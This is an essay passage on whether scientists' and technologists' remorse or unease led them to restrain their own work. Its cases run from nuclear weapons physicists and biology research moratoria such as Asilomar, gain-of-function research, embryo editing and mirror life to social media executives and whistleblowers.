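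Some of this resembles Bandura's moral disengagement, but deterrence is also a serious argument, and a scientist who believes it is not necessarily making excuses. Gusterson's study mostly missed people who found the work intolerable, because they had never applied or had already left. It is therefore better evidence of how scientists lived with doubt than of how common doubt was.

Scientists at Livermore could object strongly without refusing weapons work. Roy Woodruff, who managed research on an X-ray laser for SDI, resigned as an associate director in 1985 because he thought Edward Teller and a colleague had misled top officials about the laser's progress. He said that the laboratory then downgraded him to an entry-level job. He objected to what he saw as dishonesty, but he still supported the research.

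### Sakharov and the price of dissent

Soviet physicists who left weapons work took a greater risk than American physicists, who could usually find another job. Pyotr Kapitsa withdrew from the Soviet atomic bomb project in 1945 after a quarrel with its chief. He lost his institute and spent years working at his country house.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, objected to nuclear tests while still working on weapons. In the late 1950s he calculated that fallout from atmospheric tests would eventually kill thousands of people per megaton. In July 1961 he passed a note to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, opposing new tests, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of colleagues. Sakharov went back to work on the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested that October. He later encouraged officials to accept the 1963 treaty that banned all but underground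 tests.

Andrei Sakharov did not resign from secret work; the Soviet authorities barred him from it in 1968, after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad. In 1980, after he criticized the invasion of Afghanistan, they banished him to the closed city of Gorky for nearly seven years.

Sakharov's record is hard to reconcile with a simple link between remorse and restraint. He suffered far more than most repentant technologists, yet he continued to defend his early work on the bomb as necessary for a balance of power. He never refused to build the weapon and lost his weapons career for speaking out, so a count of resignations would miss him.

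### When a pledge costs something

A pledge involves a sacrifice only if the signer has to turn down work, money or advancement that they would otherwise have accepted. An engineer with a pending SDI proposal would have had to withdraw it, but a mathematician who never needed SDI money could sign sincerely and keep the promise without changing anything.

Precise wording makes evasion harder. The pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" rules out two specific acts involving one funder, whereas Wiener had to judge for himself which publications might help militarists. But precise wording can also leave an easy loophole, since a physicist could refuse SDI money and take an Air Force grant for similar research. Barrett considered that option and rejected it.

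Public pledges can also burden people who do not sign. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina, who had deep concerns about SDI himself, urged caution about pressuring colleagues. When most of a department has signed, a junior member may find it harder to abstain than to sign, which makes the signature weaker evidence of that person's conscience.

Charles Schwartz, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, regarded signing the SDI pledge as relatively easy. Sojourners' *Defying the Laws of Physics* reports that after signing it, he refused to teach courses for physics majors because he did not want to train future weapons makers. He was refusing part of his ordinary job, and his university had a direct interest in the work he opposed because it managed both Livermore and Los Alamos.

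## Why did biologists halt some of their own experiments?

Most of the physicists who signed pledges promised to refuse work they were not doing. Biologists have several times halted experiments they had already begun or planned to do next. They usually stopped because they feared an accident, and they gave up one kind of experiment rather than a whole field.

| Episode | Worry | Who voiced it | What stopped | For how long | What ended the halt |
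|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of a gene, 1969 | People might misuse control over human genes | The team that isolated the gene | No experiments, though one of the team left research | About two years, in his case | He went back to research |
| Recombinant DNA | Altered bacteria might spread cancer genes, toxins or drug resistance | A virus researcher, then leading molecular biologists | Two kinds of experiment | July 1974 to February 1975 | Scientists agreed on safety rules |
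| Bird flu | A virus that spreads easily between people might escape | Mainly outside scientists and government advisers | Experiments that could make the virus spread more easily | January 2012 to January 2013; US funding also stopped from 2014 to 2017 and again in 2025 | Governments set up new reviews; the latest US ban continues |
| Human germline editing | Unsafe changes that descendants inherit, and eugenics | Developers of the technique, and ethicists | Most attempts to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Since 2015 | Nothing yet, though start-ups want to end it |
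| Mirror-image bacteria | Immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria, which could then spread unchecked | Scientists, some of whom had hoped to make such cells | Some researchers' projects and some funding | Since about 2024 | Nothing yet |

### A warning from the people who isolated a gene

In November 1969 a Harvard team announced that it had isolated a single gene from a bacterium, which nobody had done before. Jonathan Beckwith, who led the team, and his colleague James Shapiro called a press conference to warn people about misuse of the science, according to Harvard Medical School. The third member, Lawrence Eron, a medical student, told The Harvard Crimson (1969) that they had released the news only "to emphasize its negative aspects". He also said they had done the work for scientific reasons and that it was fun. A review of Beckwith's memoir in American Scientist (2003) describes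 the team as equally uneasy and excited.

Shapiro then announced that he was giving up research for politics, and he spent two years teaching genetics in Cuba. He later returned to the laboratory and had a long career at the University of Chicago. Beckwith kept his laboratory and became active in Science for the People, the antiwar scientists' group. His colleagues received the press conference coolly, according to The Nation's *Against the Genetic Grain*. The next year he gave the money from a scientific prize to the Black Panthers, which did not improve their opinion of him. Eron became a specialist in infectious diseases, but he was already training as a doctor, so we can infer little about his conscience from his career.

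Only Shapiro clearly showed personal restraint, and his was temporary. The warning would have been little help in predicting the three men's careers, since all of them had joined in it.

The warning reached someone who later stopped an experiment. Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, became interested in the debate the warning started and discussed the uses of gene manipulation, including eugenics, in a course. Janet Mertz, one of his students, moved to Stanford in 1970 to work for the biochemist Paul Berg (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

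### Pollack's telephone call

Berg's laboratory was learning to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Berg wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. Mertz planned to move genes from the virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

She described her plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that altered bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

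Berg was indignant and at first saw no real danger. But some scientists he consulted thought nobody should go further until they knew more. That autumn he postponed putting the hybrid DNA into bacteria, and the postponement became indefinite when a co-worker left for another university in 1972.

Paul Berg's restraint was personal and narrow. His laboratory still joined viral and bacterial DNA in the test tube and published the result in 1972, and his work on recombinant DNA won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 1980.

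Mertz gave up more, since she might have been the first person to clone a gene. In 1972 she and a colleague found a much easier way to join pieces of DNA, and she used it to make the hybrid that her original experiment required. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had put the hybrid into bacteria, she replied that she had destroyed it. She resolved to avoid "anything concerned with recombinant DNA", finished her doctorate on the virus by other methods and left for England.

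By October 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had done a similar experiment, cloning frog DNA in bacteria with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco. Berg learned of the experiment only after they had finished, and it upset him. Morrow had seen Mertz's difficulties and chose a frog gene partly because it was less likely to raise safety concerns. Mertz's and Berg's refusals therefore kept a tumour virus out of bacteria for a time but did not slow gene cloning. Cohen and Boyer had even planned their collaboration after discussing the joining method Mertz had helped to discover.

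### Seven months without certain experiments

When Boyer described his early results at a conference in June 1973, two younger researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards. The participants voted to refer the matter to the US National Academy of Sciences, which put Berg in charge. He met six colleagues at MIT in April 1974. Berg recalled that one of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

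In July, Berg and ten others, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new drug resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. For most other work with animal DNA, they asked only for careful thought.

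Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that scientists universally observed the moratorium. They had helped to organize what followed and may remember it favourably, but some individual sacrifices are documented. The virologist David Baltimore set aside his own polio studies. Roy Curtiss, who had not signed the letter, wrote to hundreds of colleagues pledging to stop experiments he was already doing. Unlike many physicists who pledged to refuse missile defence money, these biologists had something to give up, in a field where months could decide who got credit for a discovery.

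The moratorium did not cover commercial preparations. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work, and Yi cites evidence that Berg also worried publicity about the patent would derail discussion of safety. Cohen said he would not gain personally. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They argued for three days over which experiments were dangerous. On the third evening, lawyers explained that scientists might be personally liable for an accident. Berg later said this "put the fear of God into the audience". Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine history of the affair, credits the lawyers with breaking the stalemate.

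The next morning the scientists voted overwhelmingly for a sentence that ended "the pause is over". They agreed to match the strictness of laboratory precautions to the estimated risk and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

The scientists probably halted their experiments mainly because they feared an accident, but they also wanted to keep control of their field. *Trust in Science*, an article on later gene-editing debates, quotes Berg's explanation that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". A short, voluntary halt could both prevent an accident and show politicians that they had no need to intervene.

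### The signers who regretted stopping

Politicians did try to intervene. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar statement. Soon after, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, imposed a three-month moratorium of its own. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Berg spent much of his time arguing against such laws, and Congress passed none of the restrictive bills. NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in January 1980, when it put nearly all experiments in the least restricted category.

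Some signers came to regret the moratorium. Watson called himself a "jackass" for having signed, and described the halt as "a silly emotional response" that scientists should be ashamed of. Watson (1978) is titled *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly*. Yet in 1973, when a Yale scientist suggested that five or ten deaths might be worth accepting to control cancer, Watson had objected that the people who died might have nothing to do with the research. At Asilomar, Maxine Singer, one of the organizers, asked him what had changed in six months.

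Berg was less sure. In a television interview in March 1977, he said the moratorium had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again. He later became proud of Asilomar.

Watson regretted having stopped, so his regret does not count as expressed remorse as defined here. He did follow it with action, campaigning against regulation. A list of scientists who publicly regretted their part in a dangerous technology could easily include him by mistake.

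Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments in twenty years with no documented hazard to public health. This supports Watson's view that the danger was imaginary, but nobody knew that in 1974. Fredrickson, who ran NIH when it issued the guidelines, argues that people should judge the conference by what its participants knew at the time. By that standard, a seven-month delay seems a small burden, though the rules that followed lasted much longer.

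Another criticism is that the organizers kept outsiders and awkward subjects out of the meeting. They considered inviting Signer, who proposed to talk about eugenics and control over the direction of research, but did not invite him. Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and of military uses. Beckwith and others from Science for the People sent an open letter asking scientists to continue the moratorium until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed it. The lawyers also objected, and one of them, Alexander Capron, told the scientists that weighing the risks and benefits was a social decision they were not competent to make.

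Berg and Singer replied that they had left out ethics deliberately, because time was short and the applications were speculative. *CRISPR Democracy*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that this choice narrowed the question to the risks scientists knew best and limited the kinds of regulation society could consider. That criticism has some merit. Mertz had turned against recombinant DNA partly because she thought society, not scientists, should decide whether to develop genetic engineering. The conference that grew out of her experiment did not take up that question, and Fredrickson's list of participants includes Morrow but not Mertz.

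### Bird flu researchers under pressure

By 2012 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic. Critics feared the new versions might escape from a laboratory, or that somebody would copy the work. US government advisers asked two journals to withhold the details.

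In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would pause such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, during which the advisers changed their minds and the journals published both papers. When the researchers ended the pause in January 2013, they said they had explained the benefits of the work and that several governments had reviewed their safety rules.

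These researchers expressed no remorse. They defended the experiments as important for public health when they announced the pause, and they seem to have stopped mainly to gain time to persuade their critics. The pause was still restraint, and it lasted longer than the recombinant DNA moratorium.

The US government imposed the next halt in October 2014. After accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, it stopped funding research that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017, once they had a system for reviewing such projects one by one. Reviewers later allowed both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups to resume.

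Universities had prepared for a stricter policy due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy within 120 days and to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways. His order also implied that such research might have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025).

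The White House missed its deadline for the new rules, which came out almost eleven months late, on July 28, 2026. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the policy for NIH, had told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research if officials think its benefits can never outweigh its risks. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas officials will now judge a project by its possible consequences. The policy also restricts some research abroad, and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announces more review and reporting across the life sciences.

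Some infectious disease experts fear that the policy will leave the country less prepared for a pandemic, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). The researchers' own feelings had little to do with the current halt, because politicians who distrusted the research imposed it, and many of the people who do such research opposed them.

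### Edited embryos

Most gene therapies change only the patient's cells. Germline editing, such as editing an early embryo, makes changes that the resulting person can pass on to descendants. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that many scientists thought nobody should even consider it without clear evidence of benefit and complete assurance of safety. That was easy to accept then, because nobody could edit an embryo precisely. After 2012, CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made precise embryo editing feasible.

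Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had helped develop CRISPR, soon became uneasy about it. In *A Crack in Creation* (2017), which she wrote with Samuel Sternberg, she recalls a nightmare in which Adolf Hitler, with the face of a pig, wanted her to explain the technology. In January 2015 she gathered a small group in California that included Berg and Baltimore. In *Science* that spring, the group strongly discouraged any attempt to create edited babies while scientists and the public discussed the matter.

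The group presented Asilomar as a precedent. *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2015) replied, much as Asilomar's critics had, that a halt called by experts could not replace a wider debate on ethics and politics.

Doudna's unease led her to advocacy, but there is little sign that she restrained her own work. Her laboratory was not trying to create edited babies, so she had no such work to stop. She kept developing CRISPR and helped found companies that use it. That is fairly consistent with her unease, because she objected to one use of the tool and wanted doctors to have it for others.

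In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg and CRISPR's co-developer Emmanuelle Charpentier, proposed in *Nature* that countries agree to forbid such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Doudna did not sign, and later that year she wrote in *Science* that moratoria were no longer strong enough and that the technology needed regulation.

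He Jiankui's experiment supports her. A voluntary halt depends on everyone with the necessary skill caring what colleagues think, and one person who did not care broke this one. It is also unclear how much of the restraint since then is voluntary, because many countries forbid germline editing, and since late 2015 Congress has prevented the US drug regulator from considering an application to try it.

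Calls for a moratorium have continued. In May 2025 three organizations asked for one lasting ten years. One of them, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, represents companies that develop gene and cell therapies for existing patients. These companies would lose little from a ban on edited babies, and a scandal could hurt them badly. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the request that November, citing new commercial efforts. In June 2026, after a Columbia University laboratory reported progress in editing embryos, Knoepfler's *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026) asked for a temporary moratorium. Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026) again asked for at least ten years that August.

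Several start-ups are instead pursuing germline editing. Preventive, whose founder, Lucas Harrington, trained in Doudna's laboratory, has raised $30 million to study whether it can be safe (Genetic Literacy Project, *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies*, 2025). Manhattan Genomics, first called the Manhattan Project, closed in March 2026 (Undark, 2026). By September its co-founder Cathy Tie was running a new company, Origin Genomics, and hoped to prove that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks (Stein, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026).

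### Giving up on mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror-image bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and some scientists think it is more than ten years away, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was working towards a mirror cell until she studied the risks in detail. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, and natural predators might be unable to digest it. In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against making one. In an accompanying 299-page report, they asked scientists to pause work towards mirror life and funders not to support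 it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025).

Unlike most of the worried technologists discussed so far, Adamala gave up a goal of her own. It is hard to judge how much she lost. She can still build synthetic cells from ordinary molecules, and the mirror cell was a distant prospect. But work is also easiest to stop early, before companies or whole laboratories depend on it. Collingridge's dilemma is that people at that stage usually know too little to see a reason to stop. In this case, a detailed theoretical argument convinced people without any evidence of harm.

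An earlier, vaguer argument had not stopped the work. In *Opening remarks* at a workshop on mirror life, Smith (2025) quoted a 1992 letter to *Science* whose writer warned that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life, and urged its makers to think about this before starting. The US National Science Foundation still awarded two related grants worth nearly $4 million in 2019, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*.

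Funders and academies have responded since 2024. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation refuses to fund the creation of mirror organisms. The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025. Its proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), distinguish mirror molecules, which may be useful in drugs, from mirror cells that can reproduce. Chemists can therefore support a halt without giving up their own research.

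Governments have so far mostly received advice. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded that mirror life could pose "a catastrophic threat to humanity", according to the Carnegie Endowment, which also describes an international group that is drafting policy recommendations. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American policymakers to start on laws and treaties now because these take so long.

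### Unease without remorse

Few of these biologists expressed remorse. They worried about experiments that they or others had not yet done, and in most cases no harm had occurred. Beckwith's team issued its warning after finishing its experiment, but Eron, a member of the team, did not sound sorry to have done it.

He Jiankui is the only one of these biologists who did what the others feared. In 2023 he told *The Guardian* that he had acted too quickly. By then he had opened a new gene-editing laboratory, and that year he proposed further research on human embryos.

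Scientists can also refuse work, at a loss to themselves, for reasons other than remorse. Berg and Singer mention a scientist who gave back $614,000 in research grants because he disliked the direction of molecular genetics. The scientist was John Fagan, who feared the consequences of genetic engineering and later founded a company that tests food for genetically modified ingredients. He sacrificed more than most of the scientists at Asilomar, but he acted alone and other biologists took little notice.

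In biology, unease before an experiment has predicted restraint better than remorse afterwards, but selection bias probably makes it look more reliable than it is, because biologists who had doubts and carried on are much harder to find. In 1973 Berg kept getting calls from scientists who wanted materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment". When he questioned them, he found that they had not thought about the danger at all.

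Mertz had reservations about genetic engineering when she joined Berg's laboratory, but she took on the project because putting DNA into a bacterium seemed a long way from changing people's genes. Berg had seen no serious danger. Both stopped only after Pollack, who understood the experiment but had no stake in it, pointed to a specific hazard. He could do so because Mertz, unlike the physicists at Los Alamos, was free to describe her plans to a class.

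## What came of the confessions of social media's builders?

Most of the biologists who paused their experiments acted before any harm had occurred, but the people who built social media mostly spoke after they had left the companies and billions of people were using it. From about 2017, former executives, investors and designers told audiences and reporters that they regretted what they had made. Some then campaigned or paid for alternatives, and others went on much as before. A few employees who disclosed documents or testified had more effect on the law, although they had often built less of what they criticized.

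### Seven people who said they were sorry

| Speaker | What he helped build | When he left | When he spoke publicly | What he did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sean Parker | Facebook, as founding president | 2005 | 2017 | Continued his medical philanthropy; became executive chairman of Stability AI, an image-generation company, in 2024 |
| Chamath Palihapitiya | Facebook's user growth | 2011 | 2017 | Softened his remarks and continued as a venture investor |
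| Justin Rosenstein | Facebook's like button | 2008 | 2017 | Continued at Asana, a software company he had co-founded; later founded a nonprofit |
| Aza Raskin | Infinite scroll, which loads new posts without end | Designed it in 2006 at his own small firm | 2018 | Co-founded the Center for Humane Technology |
| Tristan Harris | Google products | 2015 | 2016 | Campaigned full-time |
| Chris Wetherell | Twitter's retweet button | Before 2019 | 2019 | No visible campaign |
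| Brian Acton | WhatsApp, as co-founder | 2017 | 2018 | Gave $50 million to start the Signal Foundation, which supports a private messaging app |

All seven had stopped doing the work before they spoke, so the group is a poor test of whether remorse leads people to quit.

In one of the frankest admissions, Parker told an audience in November 2017 that he, Mark Zuckerberg and other founders had knowingly exploited a weakness in human psychology. "God only knows what it's doing to our children's brains", he said, according to Axios' *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook*. He already chaired a cancer research institute, so his work there was not a response to his regret. Reports conflict on whether he had stopped using social media. *Facebook founding president sounds alarm* (Lee) reports that he had, because it took too much time, but that he kept a Facebook account. *Sean Parker Wonders What Facebook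 Is ‘Doing to Our Children’s Brains’* (Huddleston, 2017) reports that he still used both Facebook and Twitter.

Palihapitiya's case shows how easily a wrong date can make remorse look like restraint. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Facebook confessions* says his best-known criticism of Facebook came in a "farewell message", which would mean he left in protest. He actually made it at Stanford six years after leaving.

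Rosenstein said in The Ringer's *How the Like Button Took Over the Internet* (2017) that the button had done much of what it was meant to do but also "had a lot of unintended consequences". He had left Facebook before it launched the button. At Asana he worked on software for managing office tasks, which also lets users like each other's comments, though a workplace tool doesn't compete for teenagers' free time. Leah Pearlman, who worked on the button with him, became an illustrator. She blocked her news feed but kept her Facebook page and hired someone to monitor it, according to The Guardian's *'Our minds can be hijacked'* (2017).

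Acton gave up the most money. He forfeited about $850 million in unvested shares when he left Facebook in 2017, after disagreeing with its plans to make money from WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2014. A year later, he told *Forbes* that he had sold his users' privacy. Leaving was an act of personal restraint, though he remained a billionaire and expressed remorse publicly only after he had left. His departure did not keep adverts out of WhatsApp permanently, since Meta, Facebook's parent company, began introducing them in one part of the app in 2025.

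Most of the other speakers did not disclose how much stock they still owned. Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor who became a fierce critic of the company, said he still owned shares. A critic who keeps his shares has less to gain from attacking the company than one who has bet against it, but he still profits from what he condemns.

### The ones who had objected earlier

In 2013, while still working at Google, Harris wrote a presentation urging colleagues to stop designing products that distracted people, and it spread widely inside the company. Google gave him a role studying the ethics of design, but he saw little change in its products and left at the end of 2015. His later campaign continued an objection he had made at some risk to his career.

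Two less famous employees had also tried to change their companies from inside. Sandy Parakilas warned his managers at Facebook that private information could reach the wrong hands, according to KQED's *As Views of Tech Turn Negative, Remorse Comes to Silicon Valley*. Guillaume Chaslot, who joined YouTube in 2010, tried to build an algorithm that would show viewers a range of opinions, but his bosses were not interested. After leaving in 2013, he privately warned former colleagues, again without success. He later built a website to track what YouTube recommended and said he wished he had gone public sooner.

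Harris and Raskin helped found the Center for Humane Technology in 2018. McNamee helped them, which KQED called "his penance", and Parakilas became an adviser. The centre campaigned for less addictive design, and Harris testified to Congress several times. He and several other former insiders reached a much larger audience through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary. The centre has since shifted much of its focus to AI.

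Facebook soon adopted some of the campaigners' language. Harris had called his earlier organization Time Well Spent, and in January 2018 Zuckerberg said he wanted time on Facebook to be "time well spent". The company decided for itself what the phrase meant, and changed its news feed to favour posts that started conversations between friends and family. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal documents in which researchers warned that the new system rewarded outrage.

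### Documents and testimony

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist, spent nearly three years at Facebook looking for fake accounts and other false engagement. She found that political leaders or their supporters were using them to manipulate the public in countries including Honduras and Azerbaijan. Facebook took almost a year to act on the Honduran network after she reported it. The company fired her in 2020, citing poor performance. She refused a severance payment of about $64,000 because it would have limited what she could say. She also posted a long memo to colleagues, saying she had blood on her hands.

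Zhang resembles a remorseful builder more than most whistleblowers do, because she blamed herself for the cases she had been too busy to pursue. But she had tried to stop the abuse and had not built the tools that made it possible. She took her evidence to *The Guardian* and, in October 2021, testified to the British parliamentary committee examining a draft online safety law.

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 to work against misinformation. Before leaving in 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, which she gave to *The Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the US financial regulator. According to one internal presentation, Instagram, which Facebook owned, made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. That figure came from girls' survey answers, so it could not prove that the app had caused their distress, but it gave the company reason to worry.

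She gave up her job and risked being sued. Cryptocurrency savings and support from philanthropic organizations protected her from some of the hardship that whistleblowers often face, and she later published a memoir. She seems to have felt little guilt about her own work, so her case is weak evidence that remorse leads to action.

Arturo Béjar had more reason to feel responsible. He worked on bullying and safety as an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (2026). As a contractor, he helped survey users about bad experiences. About 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. He sent his concerns to Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021, shortly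 before his contract ended, and told Congress in 2023 that they had failed to make meaningful changes.

Yael Eisenstat, whom Facebook hired in 2018 to work on political advertising, also wanted to fix the company but had no such evidence to take with her. She later said she did not know "if anybody up the chain even considered our proposals", according to University of Toronto Mississauga.

### From the leak to a settlement

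Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. State attorneys general therefore focused on how Meta designed its products and what it told the public about them. To prove deception, they needed evidence of what the company knew, which outsiders could rarely provide.

The states began their investigation after the 2021 newspaper reports, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). In October 2023, 33 attorneys general filed a federal lawsuit in California, according to New Santa Ana, a local news site, alleging that Meta had deliberately built features that addicted children. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found Meta liable in separate cases over harm to young users.

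The federal trial opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Béjar told jurors that Meta had judged staff on its main products mostly by how many people used those products and for how long. He said it was "common knowledge" at the company that children under 13 were on Instagram, and that he had found tens of thousands of them in his own research. Meta rejected the states' claims, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record on the stand. The two sides settled on August 26, before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

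*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the main terms. Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default and block most use between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. It must also stop most notifications during school hours and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) says the judge has approved the agreement and most terms will last ten years.

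Meta's payment is small relative to its revenue. The company will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion depends partly on rival platforms adopting similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. (Meta puts the total closer to $18 billion.) The guaranteed amount averages about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

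Haugen and Béjar deserve only part of the credit for this. The states obtained many more documents through their own investigation, and parents who had lost children had campaigned for years. But the leak gave investigators a good idea of what to look for, and Béjar could explain to a jury how managers made decisions.

### The case against the confessors

The media scholars Tero Karppi and David Nieborg studied "Facebook confessions", statements by former Facebook executives, investors and engineers. The speakers tended to warn that Facebook could damage democracy and exploit human psychology, then advise people to disconnect. Karppi and Nieborg called this "corporate abdication" because the people who had helped build the platform left its users to deal with the consequences. Many users could not easily leave because their work or social life depended on Facebook.

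Vice's *Silicon Valley's Apology Tour Serves the Rich and Powerful* calls the round of interviews the "Oopsie Circuit". It objects that the speakers began to apologize only after growing rich from the work. It also argues that such apologies flatter the people making them, since someone who says he accidentally broke society is also claiming to have been powerful enough to break it. One headline presented the retweet as Wetherell's creation, and he had to point out that he had built it with a team.

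Whistleblowers can exaggerate in the same way. *Whistleblower Memoirs* (Knorr, Wolter and Pentzold, 2024) examined books by former data consultants and found that the writers all believed data was a powerful instrument. A writer who wants to alarm readers about a company has a reason to accept the company's claims about how well its technology works.

In "The Prodigal Techbro", an essay for The Conversationalist (2020), the technology policy writer Maria Farrell argued that letting executives repent without losing status creates a moral hazard. People have less reason to do right from the beginning if they can take the money first and win admiration for repenting later. The former executives she describes move from well-paid jobs to book deals and think-tank money without the hardship of the prodigal son, who in the biblical parable ends up starving in a pigsty and goes home expecting to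 live as a servant.

Farrell also objected that journalists and funders who listened to former Google staff had less time for people such as Nighat Dad, who had been defending women's privacy and freedom of expression online in Pakistan. In *Story ate the world. I'm biting back* (2020), she criticized *The Social Dilemma* for centring the discussion of how to fix social media on the people who had caused its problems. She thought they would favour small repairs over changes to the industry's structure.

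Harris is an awkward example for Farrell's argument, since he had criticized Google's products from inside the company well before public opinion turned. Acton and Zhang also gave up money before they won any public approval. Parker and Palihapitiya fit better. Nobody has shown that engineers now delay objecting because they expect to be welcomed later, and experiments give only weak support to the idea that confessing makes people feel free to behave badly again. But Farrell doesn't need either claim to show that the public listened more readily to late converts than to people who had been right all along.

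The 2026 settlement also gives some support to her worry about narrow remedies. Most of its terms change defaults and features, much as a former product designer might recommend, and leave the advertising business intact. But the attorneys general who negotiated those terms were limited by the claims they had brought and by what Meta would accept.

### Did insiders succeed where outsiders had failed?

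Defenders of the confessors can reply that legislators and reporters had done little about many of the same warnings when they came from activists and academics. A former executive was harder to dismiss as someone who did not understand the technology. KQED concluded that it was "probably good news" that people who had helped create the problem were using inside knowledge to fix it.

This defends disclosure better than it defends confession. Parker could describe what the founders had intended in Facebook's first year or two, but he could say little about the company as it was in 2017. Haugen's documents were recent, and lawyers and journalists could check them whether or not they trusted her motives. Vice drew a similar line, exempting whistleblowers from its criticism because they gave the public useful information.

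Even so, outsiders began much of the legislation. The British government had proposed an online safety law in 2019, two years before Zhang and Haugen testified about the draft bill. The law passed in 2023, and its main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. The European Union had also drafted its Digital Services Act before Haugen spoke to the European Parliament. In the United States, two senators who had questioned her introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

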